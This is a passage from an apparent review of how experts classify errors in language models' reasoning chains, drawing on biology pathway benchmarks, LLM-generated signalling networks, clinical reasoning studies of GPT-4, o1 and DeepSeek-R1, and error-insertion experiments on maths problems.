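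When Zhao and colleagues, the BioMaze team, and a biology PhD student sorted the 200 wrong answers, they used four classes:

- faulty reasoning, when the model follows the right pathway but misjudges an event in it;
- omission, when it leaves out a critical step or branch of the pathway;
- an unresolved conclusion, when it gives no definite answer;
- an incomplete answer, when it leaves out something that the question asked for.

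Faulty reasoning and omission were the two important classes of error in GPT-3.5's ordinary reasoning chains. Each label applies to a whole answer, so the analysis does not show where in a chain the first error occurred.

Omissions are hard to mark step by step because there is no sentence to mark. A chain can accurately describe one branch of a pathway but omit a second branch that cancels the effect, so every step before the conclusion is true. An annotator using the independent rule would mark only the conclusion, and one using the premise-linked rule would find no false premise to link it to. Leaving out the leaky expression of the *lac* operon is a small omission of this kind.

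The class of faulty reasoning combines two kinds of error that need to be separated when studying an early false premise. A model may get a fact about a receptor wrong, or it may get the receptor's effect right but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Zhao and colleagues attribute faulty reasoning to both gaps in knowledge and difficulty with deduction. They also built PathSeeker, an agent that looks up links in a graph based on KEGG, a curated database of biological pathways, and its results give some evidence that knowledge matters. With PathSeeker, faulty reasoning became much less common and omissions became the main problem. Because the look-ups supplied facts, a good part of the faulty reasoning probably came from missing or mistaken facts. However, PathSeeker also reasons in several rounds, which could have helped by itself. The remaining omissions often came from gaps in the database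 or poor searching.

BioMaze also separates questions about a system's normal parts from questions about a perturbation, such as a mutation, an infection or an added drug. On open-ended questions, graded by a larger Llama model, Llama 3.1 8B answered 63 per cent of the normal questions correctly and 57 per cent of the perturbed ones, while GPT-3.5 answered 66 and 61 per cent. BioMaze reports an overall gap across models from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4, although GPT-3.5 did slightly better on perturbed true-or-false questions than on normal ones (61 against 60 per cent) when it wrote a chain without worked examples.

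Their explanation is that a model can often answer a normal question from common knowledge of how the pathway works, while a question about a perturbed system requires it to work out what has changed. One question concerns Flt3 ligand, a protein that stimulates blood-forming cells, in mice that lack the signalling protein Stat5a. According to the answer key, Flt3 ligand does not act on the blood-forming cells of these mice. A chain that recited the usual pathway would therefore be wrong about them, even though it would be correct for ordinary mice. Its first error would be assuming that the signal still gets through, and an annotator relying only on a textbook might well accept that step.

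Looking up the pathway helped most when something had already altered the system before the change in question. On open-ended questions of this kind, PathSeeker raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 51 to 61 per cent. Under natural conditions, accuracy was about 61 per cent with or without it.

BioMaze measured a question's difficulty by the number of steps Llama 3.1-405B took to explain the reasoning when given the correct answer and the pathway. Models answering with ordinary reasoning chains became less accurate as this number rose. Error propagation would produce this pattern, since one false step can make the later ones wrong. However, questions with longer explanations may also concern less familiar biology, and nobody annotated the steps in the models' own chains to distinguish the two causes.

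### Single links in model-generated networks

Tewari, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, tested the more recent models GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which newer models have since replaced. The study did not use reasoning chains. The researchers gave each model a list of genes and other components and asked for the direct interactions between them. Each interaction had a source, a target and an action (stimulation or inhibition). A link such as "protein A inhibits protein B" is an atomic claim of the kind that biology chains use as premises.

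Tewari and colleagues compared the models' links with three signalling networks that biologists had assembled by hand from the literature, without having an annotator mark each link. These networks describe the enlargement of heart muscle cells, the activation of fibroblasts (cells that produce connective tissue) and the response of cells to mechanical force. The researchers then turned each model's network into a set of equations, simulated changes such as adding a hormone, and compared the predictions with published experiments. The ranges in the table run from the weakest to the strongest of the three models, each averaged over ten runs.

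| Network | Curated links reproduced by the models | Experiments predicted by the models' networks | Experiments predicted by the curated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart muscle enlargement | 38–64% | 6–33% | 95% |
| Fibroblast activation | 24–60% | 17–22% | 82% |
| Response to mechanical force | 29–65% | 6–15% | 77% |

The predictions were worse than the links because a signal usually has to pass through several links in a row. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of reproducing each link, independently of the others, it will reproduce an entire four-link route only 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). This is only a rough guide because real networks have parallel routes.

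The main simulations tested missing links rather than false ones, because the researchers had first removed every link that was absent from the curated network. When they kept all the links, accuracy rose substantially for the fibroblast network but changed little or fell for the other two. The errors behind the low scores are therefore closer to BioMaze's omissions than to the false premise in the lactose chain.

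All three models did well on the binding of signalling molecules to their receptors and on pathways that are similar in many kinds of cell. They did worse on the later stages, where the signal reaches transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) and changes the expression of particular genes. Tewari and colleagues suggest that these later links may be specific to heart muscle cells. A chain that follows a signal from the receptor to the gene would therefore have its least reliable claims near the end. This is a reason to doubt that errors in biology usually begin early, although a model writing a chain has more context than one filling in a list.

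The comparison also depends on how complete the reference network is. The heart muscle network has 106 components, so there are 106², or 11,236, possible directed links. The curators included 191, and any other link that a model proposed counted as a false positive. An eLife reviewer objected that some of these links might be real interactions that the curators had overlooked. Tewari and colleagues agreed that they could not firmly call such links false, since experiments published after the curators finished might have confirmed some of them. GPT and Claude proposed many of the same extra links, which could mean that the links are real or that both models learned the same misconception from the literature. Similarly, an annotator who marks a claim as unsupported because it is not in a textbook cannot be sure that the claim is false.

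Missing links are easier to interpret. Thirty-three of the 191 curated links in the heart muscle network were missing from all ten runs of all three models.

The study is less informative about reversed links, such as the false claim that allolactose makes the repressor bind DNA more tightly. In reply to a second reviewer, the researchers compared the overall shares of stimulating and inhibiting links in the heart muscle network. Stimulating links made up 86 per cent of the curated network and 89 to 92 per cent of the links from the models. This suggests the models have a slight bias towards stimulation, but two networks can have the same shares and still differ on many individual links.

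The models reproduced 64 to 91 per cent of the reactions in a network of the central metabolism of *Escherichia coli*, one of the best-studied organisms. But most of the resulting networks either had no workable solution or predicted that the bacterium would not grow on any of the tested nutrients. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, missed two consecutive reactions of glycolysis, the pathway that breaks down glucose. A few of the networks from Gemini and Claude were nearly as accurate as the curated network, so the same model could succeed in one run and fail in another.

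Progress between model generations was limited on this task. In the 2025 preprint of the study, *Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models*, older models reproduced 24 to 58 per cent of the signalling links, while the models in the final version reproduced 24 to 65 per cent. *Exposing the Molecular Reaction Blind Spots of LLMs with PathwayQA*, also from 2025, covers nine models from that earlier period, and all of them struggled with protein reactions from Reactome, another curated database.

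### Rubrics for finished responses

Experts have also written rubrics for assessing newer models on research tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria that each earn or lose points. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents 750 tasks from OpenAI and Tacit Labs, written by 173 scientists. Every writer had a PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry, a much stricter requirement than for the MR-Ben annotators. The scientists wrote 19,020 criteria, or about 25 per task, but an automated grader applied them to the models' responses.

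A response passes if it earns at least 70 per cent of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life-sciences model, did best, passing 36.1 per cent of the tasks and earning 57.6 per cent of the points on average. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7 per cent of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 23.6 per cent.

In one task, the model receives gene-activity measurements from many spots on a slice of cervical cancer tissue and has to group the spots by cell type and recommend treatments. The rubric gives ten points for finding that no group consists of immune cells, and three for noting that checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help immune cells attack a tumour, may therefore work poorly. A model that wrongly finds a group of immune cells, and reasonably infers that these drugs could work, would lose all 13 points. The rubric would record two unmet criteria but not that the first mistake led to the second.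 An annotator using the premise-linked rule would mark the first as a new error and the second as a dependent step.

A rubric for the lactose question might give one point each for four statements:

- the cell converts some lactose into allolactose;
- allolactose makes the repressor release the DNA;
- the cell makes a little β-galactosidase even before lactose arrives;
- the amount of the enzyme rises.

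The original lactose chain would earn one point, for the first statement. The rubric would show that the chain omits the leaky expression, which no step label can show. But it would not show that steps 3 and 5 follow from the false claim in step 2, or that correcting that claim would lead to the right conclusion. The version with two false facts would earn two points, including one for reaching the correct conclusion by luck.

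A rubric describes what a good answer should contain, so it can also miss a false claim that its writer did not foresee. If a response to the lactose question added that the repressor is made of RNA, none of the four criteria would cover the error, but an annotator labeling every step the model wrote would mark it. The two methods do overlap, since rubrics can include penalties for particular mistakes and some LifeSciBench criteria require explicit reasoning steps.

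LifeSciBench also differs from the PULSE rule in how it counts repeated errors. Under its guidelines, writers should not count the same requirement twice unless the repetition covers something distinct, so a model that states one false fact five times may lose the points for it only once.

The scores suggest that reading the evidence is a weak point. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1 per cent of the text-only tasks but 28.1 per cent of those that came with files or web links. Liu and colleagues found the drop most often where a model had to extract information from large files or complex figures and then use it in a decision. When a model misreads a figure, the false premise comes from the supplied material rather than from the model's memory. An expert can check that premise against the file, which is easier than searching the literature for a fact about a repressor.

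On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the points but passed less than 20 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have overlooked a constraint, used the wrong evidence, left a calculation incomplete or failed to connect its reasoning to a useful conclusion. Only some of these failures involve a false premise, and a total score does not distinguish those from the rest. Experts would have to read the reasoning on those tasks and mark its steps to find out how often an early factual error caused the failure.

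## What clinicians found in medical reasoning

Much of the expert evidence on faulty reasoning chains comes from medicine, which already had most of the materials needed to study them. Licensing exams supply questions with answer keys, professional bodies publish guidelines that help doctors judge a recommendation, and medical teachers have rubrics for grading trainees' reasoning. Researchers who study diagnostic error had also listed the ways doctors go wrong, and several groups adapted these lists for language models.

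### Diagnosis and mechanism

A mechanistic explanation like the lactose chain runs from cause to effect, while a diagnosis mostly runs from symptoms and test results back to a disease. In *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, Sim and Chen (2025) call this abductive reasoning, or inferring the most likely explanation for what one observes. In their example, a patient has raised pressure inside the skull, blurred vision and nausea, which could point to an aneurysm (a bulging artery) or a stroke from a blocked artery. A scan then shows no bleeding or swelling, and the doctor deduces that there is no aneurysm. This deduction assumes that an aneurysm would cause visible bleeding or swelling, which the example doesn't state. An aneurysm that has not burst may cause neither.

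Doctors still need to understand mechanisms to know which symptoms a disease can produce. But a diagnosis usually depends on many findings, so a model can misread one and still identify the right disease from the others. It can also reach the wrong diagnosis without stating anything false if it gives too much weight to a minor finding. And many exam questions ask for the best next treatment, which depends on guidelines as well as biology.

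Doctors often propose a diagnosis early and then test it against further evidence, a method that Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, describe as hypothetico-deductive. An early wrong guess is therefore not necessarily an error. "This could be pneumonia" is a reasonable second step even if the patient turns out to have a blood clot in the lung. An annotator should mark the reasoning as wrong only from the point where the model treats the guess as settled without good reason.

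### GPT-4 on oncology notes

Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, tested GPT-4, now many generations old, on real patient records. Two supervised annotators first read 150 reasoning chains about 10 notes on breast and pancreatic cancer, looking for the first deviation from clinically valid reasoning in each. They developed a three-tier taxonomy of errors, adding new types until the last 25 chains produced none.

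| Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Contextual incoherence | Misunderstanding the question; redundancy; hallucination |
| Comprehension | Semantic drift (leaving the topic) | None |
| Reasoning | False association (an incorrect step) | Factual error; anchoring bias; chart context error |
| Reasoning | Missing step | Confirmation bias; premature closure; stark omission |

The annotators then applied the taxonomy to 600 chains that GPT-4 wrote in answer to 15 questions on each of 40 notes. The questions only required the model to extract information from the note. Kenaston and colleagues report an error rate of 27.4 per cent, but their breakdown by type covers 129 faulty responses, which would be 21.5 per cent of 600. Nearly all the errors were in reasoning rather than comprehension. The most common types were confirmation bias (25.2 per cent), factual error (21.9 per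 cent) and chart context error (20.2 per cent), in which the layout of the note leads the model to distort the note's contents. Every other type, including anchoring, was below 10 per cent.

In the second part of the study, GPT-4 produced 822 responses about the notes of 24 prostate cancer patients. Kenaston and colleagues removed each doctor's assessment and plan so that the model could not copy the conclusion, and added questions that called for analysis or a recommendation. Two annotators again reviewed every response. They found errors in 23.1 per cent of GPT-4's interpretations. Reasoning failures accounted for 85.4 per cent of the errors, so about 19.7 per cent of the interpretations contained a reasoning error.

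Kenaston and colleagues report that confirmation bias and anchoring were the most common types of error overall, but the pattern varied by task. Confirmation bias made up 31.6 per cent of the errors on analysis questions, while anchoring was most prominent in recommendations. After statistical adjustment, analysis questions produced fewer errors than simple extraction, and recommendations did not differ significantly from extraction, so harder tasks were not consistently more error-prone.

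In this taxonomy, annotators applied the label "confirmation bias" when the model had skipped a step to check that a piece of information suited the answer. The label covers less than its name suggests, because annotators could not see whether the model had favoured evidence for a conclusion it had already reached. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) reports that language models' errors resemble human biases, but attributes them to statistical correlations in the training data, not to human psychology.

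### Anchoring as early commitment

In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) define anchoring as relying too heavily on initial clinical information even when later information contradicts it. In their example, a patient with a history of epilepsy collapses, and a heart tracing shows complete heart block, a failure of the heart's electrical signal that can cause fainting. If a model anchors on the epilepsy, it diagnoses a seizure.

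Anchoring in this sense is a form of early commitment, but unlike the error in the lactose chain, it does not have to involve a false claim. The patient does have epilepsy, and the mistake is to base the diagnosis on it even after the heart tracing has suggested another cause. To reach "seizure", the model has to leave out or play down evidence it already has. An annotator who checks atomic claims one by one might therefore find nothing wrong until the diagnosis itself.

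The oncology study defines anchoring more loosely. Its annotators applied the label when an inaccurate step came from emphasis on a single piece of information, wherever that information appeared. Its anchoring figures therefore do not measure how often GPT-4 reached a conclusion too early.

### Reasoning errors and harmful recommendations

Kenaston and colleagues also examined whether the errors mattered to patients. Two blinded reviewers rated 487 prostate cancer recommendations from 1 (inaccurate and possibly harmful) to 5 (accurate and acceptable in practice), and compared them with the 2024 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. Recommendations with reasoning errors scored markedly lower (p < 0.0001) and departed from the guidelines more often. Confirmation bias, anchoring and stark omission (ignoring information needed for the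 answer) were most consistently linked to the lowest score.

This is evidence that faulty reasoning and harmful advice occur together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. The annotators marked text that included the final recommendation, so a plainly bad recommendation could have prompted them to find a fault in the earlier steps. Difficult cases could also cause both problems. Nobody corrected the faulty step to see whether the recommendation improved.

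The study can show little about how errors propagate because its annotators followed a version of the first-error rule, adding a second label only for a distinct failure that did not result from the first. Kenaston and colleagues also do not report where the first errors occurred, so their data cannot show whether errors near the start did more damage than errors near the end.

Diyasena and colleagues used a similar rule on GPT-5.2, a much newer model. They ran 193 questions from a British exam for hospital physicians three times in each of two modes, Instant and Thinking. The model answered correctly 1,112 times out of 1,158. For each of the 46 wrong answers, two reviewers compared the model's explanation with the exam board's and found the point where it first diverged. They gave that divergence one label and did not code the errors that followed from it. Most errors in Instant mode came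 from misreading the question or favouring a familiar diagnosis. Errors in Thinking mode were spread more evenly across the labels, and a larger share were flawed or incomplete inferences. This contrast is tentative because it rests on only 30 wrong answers from Instant and 16 from Thinking. It also covers only the type of the first error, not its consequences.

### OpenAI o1 on licensing questions

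A wrong answer does not always mean the model reasoned badly. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on the 1,273 test questions in MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The model's answers differed from the answer key on 63 questions. The researchers traced each of these to the online question bank it came from and compared the two versions.

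Twenty-six of the 63 questions (41 per cent) were flawed. Fourteen lacked a necessary figure. One of these describes a woman with burning behind the breastbone but omits the original's chest scan, which shows the scarred lungs that point to the diagnosis. The other 12 were ambiguous, and the question banks had since corrected them. In one, a three-month-old has a heart murmur, and the options include a chromosome deletion and the mother's alcohol consumption. The corrected version adds that the infant has tetany (involuntary muscle spasms), which is typical of the deletion. MedQA still has the version without this clue.

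An annotator who trusted the answer key would look for a false step in o1's answer to the original question, and might blame a step that was reasonable given the evidence supplied. The model's only fault was failing to notice the gap in that evidence. Neither o1 nor the smaller o3-mini pointed out a problem in any of the 26 questions, while the newer GPT-5.2 pointed out problems in six.

The 41 per cent is a share of o1's apparent errors, not of MedQA as a whole. Liu, Liu and Wright checked only the questions that o1 got wrong, so they would have missed any flawed question on which its answer matched the key. The test set therefore contains at least 26 flawed questions, or 2 per cent of the total.

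This left 37 confirmed failures. The two coders, a physician and a biomedical informatics researcher, used inductive coding, drawing the categories from the material instead of a prior list. Each independently coded the errors in five chains. They then met, agreed on a coding guideline, and repeated the process five chains at a time until they had covered all 37. The count for each error type follows, with one of the paper's examples.

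| Category | Type of error | o1 errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information synthesis | Misjudging the importance of findings | 11 | Stressing asbestos exposure over weight loss, anaemia and heavy smoking in a man with lung cancer |
| Therapeutic decision | Misapplying guidelines | 4 | Choosing the wrong first-line drug for a fungal infection |
| Therapeutic decision | Misjudging changing risks and benefits | 3 | Underestimating the bleeding risk of clot-dissolving treatment |
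| Therapeutic decision | Misunderstanding how a drug works | 3 | Confusing a decongestant's action with the blocking of muscarinic receptors |
| Therapeutic decision | Premature closure | 1 | Settling on a cause of erectile dysfunction without further tests |
| Diagnostic reasoning | Failing to integrate disease mechanisms | 5 | Missing that a lack of stomach acid impairs iron absorption |
| Diagnostic reasoning | Departing from the diagnostic protocol | 4 | Involving social services before ordering an urgent head scan for an injured infant |
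| Foundational principle | Misapplying ethical principles | 4 | Reporting a surgical complication before discussing it with the senior doctor |
| Foundational principle | Misinterpreting statistics | 2 | Forgetting that a P value assumes the null hypothesis |

The decongestant error is the closest to the lactose chain, since the drug stimulates one kind of receptor and the model treated it as a blocker of another. Only three of o1's errors were of this type. The most common type, misjudged importance, need not involve a false statement. *DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI o1, and o3-mini* points to a similar weakness in eye medicine. Two ophthalmologists classified the four models' reasoning errors, and the most common causes of wrong diagnoses were ignoring an important part of the patient's history and ignoring an important sign.

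One of the 37 questions depends on a chain of mechanisms much like those in biology. The patient lacks immunoglobulin A (IgA), an antibody. IgA deficiency often occurs with coeliac disease, which reduces the absorption of fat-soluble vitamins. A lack of one of these, vitamin E, can cause haemolytic anaemia (the destruction of red blood cells) and ataxia (poor coordination). The correct option was this pair of symptoms. In its reasoning, o1 linked this option to vitamin E deficiency but never linked vitamin E back to IgA. GPT-4.5 associated the same symptoms with inherited disorders such as Friedreich ataxia, a true association that did not apply to this patient, and eliminated the option.

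Such examples show where individual chains of reasoning went wrong, but the taxonomy gives each chain a single label and does not record where the error occurred, so it cannot show how often an early error led to later ones. It also covers only wrong answers. Liu, Liu and Wright acknowledge that they miss "silent failures", in which bad reasoning happens to produce the right answer.

They also gave the 37 questions to three other models. GPT-4.5 got 22 wrong, o3-mini 19 and DeepSeek-R1 23. These totals do not show that the three models are better than o1, because the researchers had chosen questions that o1 failed. The models also made different kinds of errors. Misjudged importance accounted for 11 of o1's errors but only three of DeepSeek-R1's. DeepSeek-R1's most common problem was failing to integrate disease mechanisms, which accounted for seven errors.

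### Clinicians' rubrics

Clinicians can also grade a whole chain of reasoning with a rubric. Sim and Chen cite two such rubrics, CLEVER (Clinical Evaluation for Effective Reasoning in Diagnosis) and R-IDEA (Revised-IDEA). They consider this grading valuable but slow. They also describe automatic comparisons of a model's reasoning with an expert's rationale, which take fewer resources.

R-IDEA scores clinical reasoning out of ten, with up to four points for an interpretive summary of the case and up to two each for the differential diagnosis (a ranked list of possible diseases), the explanation linking findings to diagnoses, and the consideration of alternatives. A score of six or more counts as high-quality reasoning. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues applied an adapted version to 1,008 reasoning chains from 17 models on difficult blood cancer cases in *Information-seeking failures of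 large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026). Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the chains, and the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50.

About 91 per cent of the reasoning chains scored at least six points on the rubric, and the average was 8.2. Yet the average accuracy of all 32 models in the study, including those without full chains, was only 56.3 per cent. Models with higher rubric scores tended to be more accurate (R = 0.56), but GPT-OSS 120B averaged 8.9 points with an accuracy of 56.4 per cent.

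The gap arises partly because a model can explain its diagnosis well from the evidence it has without ever ordering the test that would have changed that diagnosis. In this study the models had to request each test result, and by the last stage they were obtaining only about a quarter of the available information. A high R-IDEA score indicates that the chain reads like competent clinical reasoning, but it does not identify which step went wrong first, and neither does a LifeSciBench score.

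### Seven wrong answers by DeepSeek-R1

Sim and Chen also summarise the failures that clinicians recorded in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. It anchored on initial symptoms, omitted standard treatments, misused laboratory values and drug mechanisms, and confused similar entities. It also showed what they call a chain-of-thought mismatch, in which the chain supported one option but the model chose another.

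The original study by Moëll and colleagues was small. The model answered 93 of 100 MedQA questions correctly, and one of the researchers, an active medical professional, analysed the reasoning chains behind the seven wrong answers. The researchers accepted the answer key as correct, so some of the seven errors could be due to flawed questions like those that o1 faced.

Moëll and colleagues do not number the steps, but their descriptions show roughly where each chain went wrong. In five of the seven, DeepSeek-R1 identified the disease, drug reaction or enzyme correctly and made its decisive error afterwards. In one case, it recognised that a patient's leg had suddenly lost its blood supply, but its reasoning left out the need to give heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, before the surgery it chose. In another, it recognised a heart defect in a premature infant but chose surgery on the false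 premise that the child's age ruled out the usual drug.

In one biochemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the Km and Vmax of an enzyme that adds phosphate to glucose in most tissues. Vmax is the enzyme's top speed, and Km is the glucose concentration at which it works at half that speed. The enzyme is hexokinase, and both values are low compared with those of glucokinase, a related enzyme in the liver. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified hexokinase and its low Km, but then stated that a low Km indicates a high Vmax and answered "low" and "high". As in the lactose chain, a factual error led to a wrong answer, but here the error came near the end. Experts can easily make the same mistake. One summary in the paper describes hexokinase as having a high capacity, which contradicts the paper's own account of the right answer.

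The mismatch occurred in the case of a three-week-old baby vomiting bile. The model's reasoning chain reached the correct cause, abnormal migration of part of the pancreas, but the model then chose a different option. Moëll and colleagues nevertheless classify the case as anchoring on the more familiar blockage of the duodenum. If the chain did end with the right cause, anchoring within it cannot fully explain the wrong answer, and labeling its steps could not locate the error that caused that answer.

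Wrong answers also had longer reasoning chains, averaging 8,118 characters compared with 3,648 for right ones. Moëll and colleagues suggest that length may signal uncertainty or an attempt to rationalise a wrong conclusion. A simpler possibility is that hard questions need more text, and seven wrong answers are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### Following a diagnosis over time

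Braitsch and colleagues came closer to measuring whether an early mistake persists, because they recorded each model's diagnosis in all three rounds of a case, from the first outpatient visit to the full genetic results. A haematologist wrote the 20 cases, and other specialists reviewed them. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini graded the diagnoses by majority vote, after the researchers compared this grading with the haematologist's own scores. The study tested 32 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced.

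Of 323 runs in which the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6 per cent) had still not reached the correct diagnosis in the last round. Braitsch and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, and conclude that early errors are much harder to recover from. However, of the 307 runs that began with a correct diagnosis, 156 had lost it by the last round. The final diagnosis was therefore correct in 49 per cent of runs that started correctly and 34 per cent of those that did not, a real but modest difference.

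Some of the models' errors reflect how their answers were marked. The required diagnosis became more specific in each round, and a partly right answer counted as incorrect. In one case, most models correctly diagnosed a bone marrow disorder and later correctly updated it to acute myeloid leukaemia, but did not get full marks because they did not give the complete genetic subtype. Braitsch and colleagues note that models generally kept to the right broad disease but failed to refine it. Such errors come from missing detail rather than from an earlier false premise.

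Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. A weak model or a difficult case can lead to both a wrong first diagnosis and a wrong final one, even if the first doesn't influence the second. To measure that influence, researchers would have to give the same model the same case twice and change only the first diagnosis.

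## Experiments on whether an early error causes the wrong conclusion

Labels alone cannot show whether an early error caused a wrong answer or both had a common cause, such as missing knowledge. A model that knows little about the *lac* operon may be wrong about both the repressor and the enzyme, and it might give the same wrong answer even if someone corrected its false step. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations by changing a single step.

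A reader can sometimes test whether an early error caused the wrong conclusion by correcting it and redoing the later steps by hand. An example chain in *When the Chain Breaks* gives 1992 as the launch year of the Hubble Space Telescope and subtracts it from 2025 to get 33 years. With the true year, 1990, the answer is 35. It is harder to predict how a language model will continue after a changed step, because it may detect the change, ignore it or take another route. Experimenters therefore have the model write the rest of the chain again, preferably many times, and compare how often it reaches the right answer with and without the change.

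Inserting a false claim into a sound chain of reasoning tests whether that claim alone can cause a wrong answer. Correcting a false claim tests whether the answer was wrong because of it. If the model still answers incorrectly, something else was wrong too. Removing a step tests whether the model needed it, but the result is harder to interpret because a model can use a fact without writing it down.

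### Reversed links in a pathway

We can calculate the expected effect of errors in the simplest kind of biological chain, a pathway of *n* links in a single line, each activating or inhibiting. Suppose a model must predict whether the last component rises or falls, and it gets each link's sign wrong with probability *p*. Its answer is right whenever the number of wrong signs is even.

Let each correct sign count as +1 and each reversed sign as −1. The average for one link is (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*. If the errors are independent, the average of the product over all the links is (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ. This average is also the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one. Since those two probabilities add up to 1,

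P(right direction) = (1 + (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ) / 2.

If each link in a six-link chain has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong (*p* = 0.05, *n* = 6), all six links are right 73.5 per cent of the time (0.95⁶), and the direction is right 76.6 per cent of the time. In about 3 per cent of chains, the answer is right only because errors cancel. This happens more often as the error rate rises. At *p* = 0.2, all the links are right in 26.2 per cent of chains and the direction is right in 52.3 per cent, so half of the correct answers come from chains with errors.

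The same formula predicts the result of an experiment that fixes the first link and leaves the other five to chance, again with *p* = 0.05. The model gets the direction right 79.5 per cent of the time if the first link is correct and 20.5 per cent if it is reversed, a drop of 59 percentage points. Reversing the last link instead would cause the same drop, so in this calculation an early error is no worse than a late one.

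The calculation assumes that the pathway has no branches or feedback, that every link has the same error rate, and that the model combines the signs correctly. It also leaves out omissions, which were common in the BioMaze answers. Finally, it assumes that one error does not make another more likely and that the model never corrects an earlier step. These last two assumptions matter most for early errors, because more steps follow an early error than a late one. In those steps, the model can add false claims that fit the error, but it can also recheck its work and catch the error.

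### Idle errors

Some errors have no effect on the answer, even though nothing cancels them, because the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Suppose the lactose question concerned a strain of *Escherichia coli* that makes no lac repressor. A model might wrongly write that allolactose makes the repressor bind DNA more tightly. It might then state that this strain has no repressor, so nothing blocks transcription, and conclude that adding lactose leaves the already high level of β-galactosidase unchanged.

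The claim about allolactose is still false, and an annotator would mark it as the first error step. But correcting or deleting it would not change the conclusion, because there is no repressor for allolactose to act on. Claude 2's mistake about fossil hominids in the MR-Ben question on the appendix also had no effect on its conclusion. Premise links reveal such errors, since no arrow runs from them to the conclusion.

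### Wrong first steps in competition mathematics

The strongest claim that early errors matter comes from mathematics. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers. They sampled 64 reasoning chains per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and dropped the problems that it always or never solved, which left 38. They defined the first step as everything the model wrote before it first used the word "Alternatively".

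To classify a first step, the researchers stopped the model's reasoning there and made it answer. They counted the step as correct if the answer was right and as incorrect otherwise. They then compared this early answer with the one the model gave after its full chain of reasoning. Final accuracy dropped by 40 per cent when the first step was incorrect. The drop was 43 per cent on the hardest third of the difficulty scale and 33 per cent on the easiest third. Another small model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern.

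An "incorrect" first step in this sense may contain no error and only be unfinished. The printed example is a problem about colouring the sides of the squares in a two-by-two grid. The model's first step restates the problem, correctly counts 12 segments, and raises the question of how to proceed. The accompanying notes list two "mistakes" in it. One is the assumption that each square has two shared and two unshared sides, which is true of this grid, and the other is an unnecessary abstraction, so an annotator would find no false premise in the step.

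The 40 per cent figure is also a correlation. Difficult problems lead to both poor starts and wrong answers, and the three difficulty bands only partly control for difficulty. Comparing good and poor starts on the same problem would control for it better.

In a second experiment in the same study, Liao and colleagues did change a step. They took the model's final write-up of a correct solution, deleted the sentences that announced the answer, and changed the last remaining number by 1 or 10. In one case, the text correctly arrives at the fraction 100/13 but then gives the sum of 100 and 13 as 103. They put the altered text at the start of a new chain, added "Alternatively", and let the model continue. In the comparison condition, they left the number correct.

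| Model | Accuracy with the correct number | Accuracy with the altered number | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.4% | 64.4% | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 100.0% | 85.8% | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.0% | 46.6% | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100.0% | 74.7% | 25.3 |
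| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100.0% | 78.7% | 21.3 |

Only the number differs between the two conditions, so the drops are good evidence that an inserted error can cause a wrong answer. A model that accepted the altered number would fail every time, so the middle column is roughly a recovery rate. The largest models recovered in at least three-quarters of cases. Size does not fully explain the differences in recovery, since the 1.5B model recovered far more often than the 7B one.

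The inserted error is easier to recover from than the one in the lactose chain. It comes at the end of a complete and otherwise correct solution, and the model can find it by adding 100 and 13 again. Nothing in the lactose chain shows that allolactose weakens the repressor's binding to DNA, so a model would have to recall that fact despite having just written something that contradicts it.

Liao and colleagues also tried selecting good beginnings. They generated 64 beginnings of 512 tokens (word fragments) each, scored them with a process reward model, and continued only the best 16. By the published scores, the majority answer from these 16 chains was right more often than the majority answer from 16 unselected chains, by an average of 2.8 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, the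 average advantage was 0.4 points, or less than one question. The beginning may matter less in science, or the scoring model, which was built for mathematics, may score chemistry and biology inaccurately.

### Errors that never reach the answer

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reached the apparently opposite conclusion that most false steps in reasoning models' chains do not lead to a wrong answer. They divided 1,260 chains into units of a sentence or less and used Gemini models to link each unit to the earlier ones it relied on and to judge whether each step was valid. The questions came from AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and a set of debating topics. The researchers had annotated 31 other chains by hand to develop the scheme.

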